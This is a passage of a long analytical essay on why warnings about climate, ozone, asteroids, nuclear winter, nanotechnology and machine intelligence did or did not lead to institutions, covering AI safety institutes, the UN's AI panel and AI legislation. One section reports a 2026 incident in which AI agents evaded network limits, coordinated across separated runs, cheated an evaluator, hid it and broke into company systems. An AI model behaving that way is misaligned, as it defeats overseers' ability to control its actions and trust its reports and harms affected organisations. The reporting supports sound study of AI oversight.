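In November 2023, 58 years after Good published his article on the intelligence explosion, Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where he and Turing had worked on German codes. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration, as did the European Union. The declaration warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and listed problems of control among the possible causes.

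Britain opened its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States announced one the same week. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada had their own by the end of 2024. The institutes test models for dangerous abilities, often before release, but they mostly depend on developers for access. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names reflected a turn towards national security and competition, though both bodies kept testing models. Both have survived a change of governing party, which is some evidence that they are institutions that don't depend on one leader.

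The governments at Bletchley also asked Bengio to lead a review of research on general-purpose AI. The review became the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025 and second in February 2026. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each named someone to an advisory panel, but Bengio and his writers had the final say over the text.

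These experts examined loss of control as a subject in its own right, whereas White House officials had set the worry aside in 2016. In the 2025 edition, some experts considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. Charney's group had also been unsure, but it could give its range in degrees and explain which clouds and ice sheets made it so wide. The 2025 report gives readers no way to work out which experts are nearer the truth.

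At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, a moderator asked Bengio what had changed between the two editions. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he pointed to the rapid rise of AI agents, which can work for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another under less human oversight. Three months later, agents at OpenAI began to do all of this in ways nobody there had intended.

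### Forty experts and a recorded vote

In September 2024, the United Nations' advisers on AI called for a group of scientific experts modelled on the IPCC, as The Star reported in *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Governments agreed to create one that same month. The UN General Assembly set out the group's terms in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

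The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, hold four seats between them. The panel may not deal with military AI, including the case Wiener considered most serious, a machine that decides when to fire nuclear weapons.

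Member states disagreed when the Assembly had to appoint the members. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and in February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

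The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said her government would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing his links with a state-owned bank. China wanted the panel to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computers, skills and data. Britain asked the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

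In the UN's summary of the meeting, speakers mostly discussed sovereignty, independence and fair shares for developing countries, and hardly any mentioned machines escaping control. Most of the 117 governments probably voted to gain a say in a technology that other countries own, so we can infer little from their votes about whether they found the old warning credible.

### The first report and the Geneva dialogue

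The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel (2026) covered topics including health, farming, jobs, elections, child safety and the languages that AI serves badly. Loss of control takes up a small part of the report, but the panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its members declared broad agreement, though none had to endorse every point.

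The UN panel's report centers on an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. Suomi had made the same point about carbon dioxide in 1979. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, had also used the phrase in his 2025 safety report, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than the agreement between JASON's physicists and Charney's specialists, who had used different models.

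The panel also reported that outsiders can check very little. Companies largely design the methods used to test their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. The public scores go out of date quickly. In July the panel reported that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 74.2% on the same test for a model that could use tools.

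States discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that Guterres called for a global mechanism that puts children's safety first, while the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, spoke about sexual deepfakes of women and girls. People already suffer these harms, so it is not surprising that the speeches focused on them. The Dialogue's two co-chairs write a summary, and no government has to sign anything.

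### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around limits on their network access and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. No person directed the individual steps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the case in its first thematic brief, a short study summarised in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel drew on both companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research, and published the brief on 21 September.

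In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew the ordinary lesson that people had neglected basic security. Its more worrying lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen.

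Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject this reading in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Dignum had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel. The three argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and leaves the rules unenforced. They would rather hold the company liable than treat its conduct as a technical mystery.

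This explanation of what went wrong closely resembles Wiener's bottle factory, which follows its instructions and ruins its owner. The panel had also put neglected security first, so the two sides disagree more about the remedy than about the cause. Liability works well when a victim like Hugging Face can sue for a loss that the company can pay, but as the panel pointed out, it helps less when the loss is too large for any company to cover. Tucker and colleagues have the better case on language, because the panel had explained that words such as "cheat" were only shorthand for behaviour, and then wrote that agents "willingly" gave up a reward for the sake of their group.

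### Who approves the text

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the experts** | Governments nominate authors, and officers whom they elect make the selection | The chair picks the writers; governments name an advisory panel | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them |
| **Who approves the text** | Government delegates, line by line for the summaries | The chair and writers | The panel's members |
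| **How often it reports** | A full assessment every six or seven years | Every year | Every year, with briefs in between |
| **Policy recommendations** | None | None | None |

The main difference between the IPCC and the UN's AI panel is who approves the text. A government that distrusts the IPCC can send delegates to dispute individual sentences. With the UN panel, its best chance to object is when the General Assembly appoints the members, which is when the United States objected.

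In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, makes the case for involving governments in the panel. His bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts, but rich countries fiercely opposed anything that might let governments influence it. Oweke warns that if scientists work in complete isolation from governments, policymakers may find their results irrelevant. The history of the IPCC supports him. Ripert, who chaired the climate treaty talks, thought officials became more ready to negotiate because the IPCC had made them learn the subject. The AI panel's co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year, but diplomats can attend these sessions without learning much.

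A government can leave an assessment body even after approving its summaries for decades. American delegates had been approving the IPCC's summaries since 1990, but in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the panel.

Defenders of the expert model reply that the IPCC's method is too slow for AI. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow more than a thousandfold during one six-year IPCC cycle. That is a strong argument against the cycle but a weaker one against government approval, because delegates usually need only a week or two to approve a summary. Most of the six years goes into writing and reviewing the chapters, and the IPCC finished its first report in 21 months. Governments could probably approve a ten-page summary on AI every year.

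A better reason to keep governments out is that approval requires consensus, so one hostile government can hold up the whole text. The United States opposed the panel's existence, so a report that needed its consent might never have appeared.

The panel's speed and independence also have drawbacks. Oweke notes that its thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and that it has no agreed working rules because governments could not settle on any. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the companies it assessed. Keeling also took money from industry, but other laboratories could check his measurements of the air. Readers have more reason to care who funds a panel,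 because nobody can check its choice of words in the same way.

### A definition without people in it

In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the UN panel's definition of AI and compares it with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act also left the phrase out, but described AI as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN panel mentions neither objectives nor designers. It describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from experience. Salvaggio thinks this makes AI look like something that came from nowhere, and that governments that copy the definition will forget to hold AI's makers responsible.

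He is right about the wording, and "experience" is an odd name for a collection of text, but it is less clear that the definition misled the panel. In the same report, the panel cites an estimate that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and notes that such companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. The IPCC's definition of climate change does not mention people either. It covers any lasting change, whether natural or human, while the climate treaty counts only the change that people cause. The IPCC still concluded that people are warming the planet. But the omission is larger for AI because, unlike carbon dioxide, every AI model has a developer who could have built it differently.

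### What had arrived by 2023

Governments began to act on warnings about machine intelligence in 2023, after ignoring them for decades. By then people had seen what the machines could do, researchers had published trends, famous insiders had spoken up and the public was worried. The order of events helps distinguish between these possible explanations, and is easiest to follow in Britain, which moved first.

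| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter, signed by Bengio among others, asks for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| 29 March | Britain publishes an AI policy with no new regulator |
| 24 April | Britain announces £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models |
| 1 May | Hinton says publicly why he left Google |
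| 30 May | Hinton, Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies sign the statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Britain announces the safety summit |
| 2 November | Britain opens its AI Safety Institute |

Measured trends fit this order worst, because no government founded a body to study control in response to OpenAI's 2018 chart of training compute or its 2020 scaling law. Macron had also suggested his panel two months before the chart appeared. The trends may still have had an indirect effect by persuading specialists. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to build "God-like AI", citing, among other evidence, a hundred-millionfold increase in training compute over ten years. In June the British government put him in charge of its AI taskforce.

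Visible capability is a better explanation. ChatGPT came before all the British decisions, and it also changed the EU's AI Act, which was already under way. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and negotiators added them in 2023. But an impressive machine had not been enough in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in front of an enormous audience. The White House still concluded that year that superintelligence should have little impact on policy. Perhaps ChatGPT had more effect because ministers could try it on their own work.

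ChatGPT's release did not by itself make the British government focus on loss of control. Four months later, ministers still wanted no new regulator, and they first presented the taskforce largely as a way to build up British AI. Its emphasis moved to safety in the following weeks, and the summit announcement came eight days after the insiders' statement. Most likely, the technology got the government's attention and the insiders told it what to worry about. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds after seeing what the new models could do.

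The role of public alarm is the hardest to judge. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 52% by August 2023. The public was therefore not alarmed at once, and its concern grew in the same months that insiders were giving their warnings. That concern may have encouraged politicians, but it could equally be another result of the same causes.

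All four factors had grown stronger by 2026: models were far more capable, METR had added a new trend, employees were resigning from AI companies with public warnings, and people were more worried. Yet over the same period the American government went from signing the Bletchley declaration to voting against the UN panel. Whatever made international assessment possible in 2023 was evidently not enough to keep a government committed once it saw AI mainly as a contest with China.

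### The grade AI has reached

By December 2026 AI had a monitoring programme, an assessment body and a regulator, but no negotiating forum. The monitoring is national and relies on developers' cooperation. The assessment body is a UN panel with an insecure future. The General Assembly gave it no new money, so it depends on existing UN resources and donations, which so far have come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The Assembly may decide at a review in its 2027–28 session, before the first members' terms end, whether to continue the panel.

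The Global Dialogue may move slightly closer to negotiation at its second meeting, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. About two years after the IPCC was founded, the General Assembly set up a committee to write a climate treaty.

The EU's AI Act entered into force the year before the UN's AI panel was created, whereas climate had an assessment body 17 years before the EU capped emissions. One reason may be that a single large market can regulate AI alone. A developer that wants European customers has to follow European rules wherever it trains its models. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models under the act. California and New York have also passed laws on the most advanced models.

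The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are, has no federal regulator for them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that have not become law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

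Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing what Wiener and Good feared, but most of its measures would not start until 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in the summer of 2028.

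## The same explanation applied to ozone, asteroids, nuclear winter and nanotechnology

By 1988 the climate warning had a calculable mechanism, a measured trend, a sponsoring discipline and official assessments, while in 1970 the machine-intelligence warning had none of these. These two cases cover only two of the 16 possible combinations of four factors that can each be present or absent.

The warnings about ozone, asteroids, nuclear winter and nanotechnology allow two tests of the explanation. A single institution founded without a given factor shows that the factor isn't necessary, and a single warning that had every factor in a set but led to no institution shows that the set isn't sufficient. Cases in which every factor and an institution appear together are less useful, because they fit almost any explanation.

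### Ozone: a committee before the hole

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a theory about what happens to CFCs from spray cans and refrigerators in the stratosphere, where the ozone layer is. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up that far.

1. Ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule.
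2. The chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom out of an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen.
3. The chlorine passes that oxygen atom to another loose one, which makes more ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine to start again.

One chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules, and ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs stay in the air for 40 to 150 years and that, at the 1974 rate of production, the air would eventually hold 10 to 30 times as much of them as it did that year. They also warned that any damage would probably keep growing for some time after people first noticed it.

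Governments responded quickly. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) backed an ozone programme in April 1975, ten months after the theory appeared, according to its own history. Industry rejected the theory, but the US National Academy of Sciences confirmed it in 1976, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Montreal Protocol*. In March 1977 representatives of 32 countries adopted a research plan, and in May UNEP set up a Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer to oversee it. The committee met regularly until the mid-1980s, so it counts as an institution. The United States began a ban on CFCs in most spray cans on 17 March 1978, which EBSCO's *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States* attributes to three agencies. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps.

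Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. The plan, reprinted in UNEP's *World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* (1981), said that the data were too poor to assess what either the damage or the remedies would cost. Four years after the plan, the committee reported in UNEP's *An Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and Its Impact* (1981) that CFCs in the air had risen steadily for a decade but that total ozone had not changed significantly between 1970 and 1979. The ground stations could not have detected a change smaller than about 2%, and perhaps not one smaller than 4%. Models predicted an eventual loss of 5 to 10%, a little less than the committee had expected the year before.

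In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this ozone hole. It forms because chlorine reacts on the surfaces of ice particles in very cold polar clouds. In 1974 Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases, and had written that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles. The mechanism they described was real and calculable, but the calculations had missed the most serious damage.

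When scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985, UNEP's ozone committee was eight years old, and countries had adopted the ozone convention two months earlier. The discovery may well have hurried governments into the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, in which they agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. However, the expedition that firmly tied the hole to chlorine announced its results two weeks after they signed.

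American support for the protocol was not assured. Declassified records in Wampler's *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s* (2015) show that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and other officials questioned the science and the cost to industry, and that President Reagan had to overrule them. State Department lawyers had argued for signing because the Environmental Protection Agency had already said that CFCs posed a large risk, so the courts would probably force it to restrict them anyway. Without a treaty, American companies would face limits that their foreign competitors did not.

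The ozone case supports most of the original explanation. A calculation, an existing profession of atmospheric scientists and an academy's endorsement led to an institution without a visible disaster. The evidence of a trend was only partial, because scientists could measure the cause but not the effect. The same was true of the Keeling curve, which recorded carbon dioxide and not warming.

### Asteroids: a risk that is not rising

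Asteroids fit the definition of a long-range warning only loosely, since no human activity causes them. They are useful here because they let us examine the calculation separately from the trend.

In 1941 the astronomer Fletcher Watson estimated how often asteroids hit the Earth, after others had discovered the first three known to come close to it. For almost forty years hardly anyone took an interest. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an impact had killed off the dinosaurs, and NASA held a workshop on the danger the following year. In 1989 an asteroid passed close to the Earth, and a society of aerospace engineers took the matter to Congress. A House committee then told NASA to study how to find such objects. NASA quotes the committee as writing that the chances of a large impact were "extremely small", but that the consequences were so large that it was "only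 prudent" to prepare.

I. J. Good had made the same argument about ultraintelligent machines in 1970, granting that the chance of an early one might be small. For asteroids, the argument included estimates of the risk. An object more than a kilometre or two across would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world, and one larger than a kilometre hits Earth between once and several times in a million years. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, put each person's risk of dying this way at about one in a million per year, which is the risk if an impact kills a quarter of humanity once every 250,000 years.

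Congress could also see from the numbers what it would be buying. NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, the study's January 1992 report, proposed six new telescopes at a cost of about $50 million, plus $10 million a year to run them. In two decades they would find more than 90% of the threatening asteroids over a kilometre wide. Most of the work of dealing with the risk is finding the asteroids, because astronomers can then calculate their paths for decades ahead, and nearly all of them will turn out to miss Earth.

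Even so, NASA did not build the telescopes. Morrison, who had led the study, recalled that the idea had very little support outside the committee. In *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, Landis, Johnson and Fast trace the change to July 1994, when astronomers watched the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. NASA founded its programme in 1998 to find 90% of the large asteroids within ten years, and it refurbished old telescopes instead of building new ones. It reached the goal at the end of 2010. Congress also wanted 90% of smaller asteroids, those over 140 metres, found by 2020, but in 2014 the agency's inspector general put the share found at about 10%, according to Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (2014).

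The rate of asteroid impacts was not rising when an institution was set up in 1998, so institutions can form without a rising trend. Watson's calculation did not lead to an institution, so a calculation alone is not enough.

### Nuclear winter: three reviews and no body

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would set fire to cities, forests and oil fields, and that the smoke might block out the Sun for weeks. Crutzen later shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first detailed calculation of how much smoke a nuclear war would produce, how much sunlight the smoke would block, and how far temperatures would fall. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons cooled the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25°C.

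"Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions" (1983) used a model of a single column of air, as Manabe and Wetherald had for carbon dioxide in 1967. The nuclear winter model had no oceans to keep the land warm. In 1986 Stanley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling. The amount of smoke a nuclear war would produce was even harder to settle. A US National Academy committee took 180 million tons as its central case but thought anything from 20 million to 650 million plausible. The top of that range is more than 30 times the bottom, compared with three times for Charney's range for warming.

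Official and scientific bodies took the warning seriously. The Academy's committee concluded in December 1984 that there was a clear possibility of severe effects. In 1985 a committee of the International Council of Scientific Unions, a sponsor of the Villach conference, published a review by about 300 scientists from some 30 countries. They thought more people might starve than die in the explosions. A group of experts appointed by the United Nations reported in 1988, the year governments founded the IPCC.

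No standing body followed. The nearest thing is a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, which the General Assembly decided to create four decades later, in December 2024. The panel is due to report in 2027, and its mandate covers only that study.

Nuclear winter is the hardest case for the original explanation. It had a mechanism, a profession able to study it and more official assessments than ozone had in 1977. It even had part of a trend, because outsiders could estimate the world's warhead count, which rose until 1986. A defender of the explanation could argue, with some force, that the smoke estimates were too uncertain, or that nuclear weapons already had treaties and negotiators and did not need another body. But the nuclear powers also did not want the obvious remedy. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the findings only strengthened the case for deterrence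 and missile defence, which were already its policy.

### Nanotechnology: two warnings about very small things

The closest match to the machine-intelligence warning appeared in 1986, when the engineer Eric Drexler imagined in *Engines of Creation* molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If they escaped and fed on living things, they might reduce the natural world to what he called grey goo. The science journalist Roger Highfield quotes his warning that such machines could "remake our world or destroy it".

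Drexler calculated that if a machine copied itself in 1,000 seconds and every copy did the same, the number would double 36 times in ten hours and reach 68 billion. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, although he noted that they would run out of raw materials long before then. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody had built such a machine, and the 1,000 seconds was an assumption. Good's intelligence explosion has the same weakness, since it also assumes a machine that nobody had built.

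The warning spread in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote about self-copying machines in *Wired*. The US government began a large nanotechnology programme the same year. In Britain the future King Charles took an interest, and the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a review. They found no evidence that self-copying machines were likely in the foreseeable future and set the subject aside. *The future of nanotechnology*, which the physicist Richard Jones published the same year as the review, likewise called the grey goo vision "probably wide of the mark". Drexler himself argued in 2004 that useful factories would not need self-copying machines, so nobody had a good reason to build dangerous ones.

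The Royal Society's review, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), expressed much more concern about a less dramatic risk, that people might breathe in or absorb the very small particles manufacturers were already putting into products such as sunscreen. It called for immediate research on this risk and for rules to limit exposure. Toxicologists already studied soot and asbestos, and could measure a dose and its effect on an animal's lungs. In 2006 the OECD set up a standing working party on the safety of manufactured nanomaterials.

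Nanotechnology produced two warnings, one about particles and one about self-copying machines. The particle warning, which had measurements and a profession behind it, led to the institution. The original explanation predicts this outcome, but so does the simpler explanation that the particles existed and the self-copying machines did not.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "partial" under official assessment means officials or an academy considered the danger and dismissed it. "Cost" means the cost of doing what the warning seemed to require, usually far more than the cost of a committee. Climate has two rows because Keeling's measurements came thirty years before the IPCC.

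| Case | Mechanism | Trend | Discipline | Official assessment | Visible event first | Cost of acting | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 1958 | Present | Absent | Partial | Absent | No | High | Keeling's programme |
| Climate, 1988 | Present | Present | Present | Present | No | High | IPCC |
| Ozone, 1977 | Present | Partial | Present | Present | No | Low at first | UNEP's committee |
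| Asteroids, 1998 | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Yes | Low | NASA's programme |
| Nuclear winter, 1980s | Present | Partial | Present | Present | No | High | None |
| Self-copying nanomachines, 2004 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | No | Low | None |
| Machine intelligence, 1970 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | No | Low | None |
| Machine intelligence, 2023 | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes | High | Britain's AI Safety Institute |

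Three of the four factors are not necessary. NASA founded its asteroid programme without a rising trend. Keeling also began his measurements without one, since a trend can't be seen until someone starts measuring, and his programme had no official assessment behind it. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute when nobody could calculate the risk of losing control of a machine. The White House had already said in 2016, in the best-known official review of that risk, that it should have little effect on policy.

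The sponsoring discipline still holds up as an explanation, since every institution in the table had at least part of one. The biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974 also fit, because they had a profession and an agency that funded its work, though they had no figure for the risk and no trend. This support is weaker than it looks, because "partial" can be interpreted loosely. A few hundred people worked on AI safety in 2022, and someone who wanted the factor to fail could call that absent.

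It is harder to say whether all four together are sufficient. Nuclear winter had three and part of the fourth, so a defender of the explanation can attribute the outcome to the missing part. The climate warning had all four by 1979, but the IPCC was not founded until nine years later. If the claim is only that an institution follows eventually, almost no evidence could refute it.

### Cost and visible events

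Cost does not predict which warnings led to an institution. Slowing all AI research would have been cheap in 1970, when it consisted of a few laboratories, and very expensive in 2023, when the institute was founded. Dealing with climate change was expensive in 1988, but governments founded the IPCC anyway, some of them because a panel would cost less than a treaty.

Cost better explains what institutions achieve. The ozone committee led to binding worldwide cuts ten years after it began, and NASA reached its goal for large asteroids about two years late. According to Wampler, limits on greenhouse gases affect energy, manufacturing and transport, while limits on CFCs affected far fewer companies. The CFC cuts also worked. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Antarctic ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 if current policies stay in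 place, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

A visible event is not necessary either. UNEP set up its ozone committee eight years before the ozone hole was reported, and the WMO asked for a climate panel a year before the hot summer of 1988. A visible event is also not enough. Computers beat the world's best players at chess and Go, but no government responded by founding a body to study whether people could control such machines.

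But events may make up for missing calculations. Every institution in the table had either a calculable mechanism or a visible event behind it, and the asteroid programme had both. The 1970 warning about machines and the warning about grey goo had neither. Officials likewise consulted the atomic scientists seriously only after Hiroshima. Perhaps officials need either to calculate a danger or to see some of it. Nuclear winter shows that a calculation does not guarantee a response.

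This idea should not get much credit for fitting the table, because it came from looking at the table. It needs to be tested on warnings that played no part in suggesting it. The table's eight rows are also far too few, because the six factors, including the two rival explanations, can combine in 64 ways even without the partial marks.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. People remember these warnings because they led to something or were frightening enough to make a good story. Old journals probably contain other warnings that had sound calculations and respectable professions behind them but that no official ever read. If there are many, a calculable mechanism matters less than it seems to here. The marks also depend on hindsight. Anyone who knows that the IPCC exists will easily see a strong profession behind it in 1988, and someone else might count Moore's law as part of a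 trend for machine intelligence in 1970.

The cases also influenced one another. Agreement on ozone changed minds at Villach, and some of the scientists who calculated nuclear winter had earlier calculated how dust from an asteroid would darken the sky. Unlike governments in 1970, governments in 2023 knew what a scientific panel was and how to set one up, but the table has no column for this difference.

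## Whether the climate warnings were heeded

A warning is meant to prevent harm, so founding an institution is an odd measure of its success. Governments now monitor, assess and negotiate about carbon dioxide, but its annual average concentration at Mauna Loa has risen every year since Keeling began measuring it. "Heeding" a warning can mean at least four things.

1. Officials notice it. In February 1965 President Johnson told Congress that burning fossil fuels was steadily adding carbon dioxide to the air.
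2. They pay someone to study it, as they paid Keeling in 1958 and Charney's group in 1979.
3. They found an institution, such as the IPCC in 1988.
4. People change the activity that the warning was about.

These need not happen in order, since Keeling had been measuring for seven years before Johnson spoke. The fourth sense can mean strictly that emissions fall, or more leniently that they are lower than they would have been without the warning. Anyone can check the strict version against a table of emissions, but the lenient one requires guessing what emissions would otherwise have been.

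### Emissions since 1957

| Year | What happened | Fossil carbon dioxide emissions, billion tons | Carbon dioxide in the air, ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Revelle and Suess's paper | 8.2 | No reading (316.0 in 1959) |
| 1988 | Governments found the IPCC | 21.9 | 351.7 |
| 1992 | Countries adopt the climate convention | 22.5 | 356.5 |
| 2015 | Countries adopt the Paris Agreement | 35.4 | 401.0 |
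| 2026 | Latest projection | 38.2 | 427.7 |

The emissions up to 2015 come from *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026), and the concentrations come from NOAA (2024). The last row comes from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, which gives a global average concentration instead of Mauna Loa's. It also subtracts the carbon dioxide that cement slowly reabsorbs, so its emissions figure is slightly low for this comparison.

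By the strict version of the fourth sense, the warnings have failed. Emissions are about three-quarters higher than when governments founded the IPCC. They fell by 3% in 1992, the year of the convention, because the Soviet economy had collapsed.

Growth in fossil emissions slowed after the oil price jump of 1973, but not after the IPCC was founded in 1988. Emissions grew by about 4.6% a year from 1957 to 1973, by 1.7% a year from then until 1988, and by 1.8% a year from 1988 to 2015. Growth slowed again only after 2015, to about 1% a year.

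Of all the carbon dioxide people had emitted from fossil fuels and cement by the end of 2024, 59% was released after 1988, or about 1,090 billion tons. Frumhoff (2014) had pointed out in *Global Warming Fact* that the share was about to pass half. The IPCC estimates that each 1,000 billion tons warms the Earth by about 0.45°C, so emissions since its founding in 1988 account for roughly half a degree.

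The 59% figure is slightly less damning than it sounds. If any activity grows steadily by 2.5% a year, about 59% of its total to date falls within the latest 36 years, whatever happened at the start of that period. The figure shows that emissions kept growing, but it doesn't show that people became more reckless after 1988.

### The case that the warnings failed

*Past, Present and Future* (Hecht, 2014) describes several warnings that officials noticed, passed on and sometimes studied. In September 1969 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Richard Nixon, wrote to a colleague that rising carbon dioxide could warm the Earth by 7°F and raise the sea ten feet by 2000. Both figures were far too high, and from them he concluded only that the administration "ought to get involved with" the subject.

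Three years later two geologists wrote to Nixon about a possible deterioration of the climate, by which they mainly meant a new ice age. The White House passed their letter to the State Department, which passed it to a committee on atmospheric science. The committee judged the topic to be of paramount importance, and its support helped bring about a national research programme, which Congress established in 1978. Hecht thinks well of this research but concludes that after more than 40 years there had been no significant effort to reduce greenhouse gases in the air.

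Loetscher's thesis, *A History of Unsustainability* (2022), makes the harsher argument that the executive branch "refused to act on climate change" and helped to delay climate policy. It follows the White House science office from 1957 to 1992 and examines how presidents' advisers received scientific reports, many of which the office had itself requested from the National Academy of Sciences. On her account, the Reagan administration used seemingly divergent assessments to justify waiting. Under George H. W. Bush, American delegates then weakened the conclusions of the IPCC's first report and kept mandatory targets and timetables for cutting emissions out of the 1992 convention.

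This argument is stronger for the later years than for the earlier ones. In 1983 the Academy advised that the near future would be better spent on research than on changing fuels, so officials who put research first were following expert advice. By 1992 the IPCC had issued its first report, and officials who still asked for more certainty could no longer say that scientists had told them to wait. Some of them may have honestly believed that cuts would cost too much, but more research on clouds would not have changed that reason for not acting.

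Most of the growth in emissions since 2000 has come from China, which now produces 32% of the world's fossil emissions, so American delay also can't explain everything.

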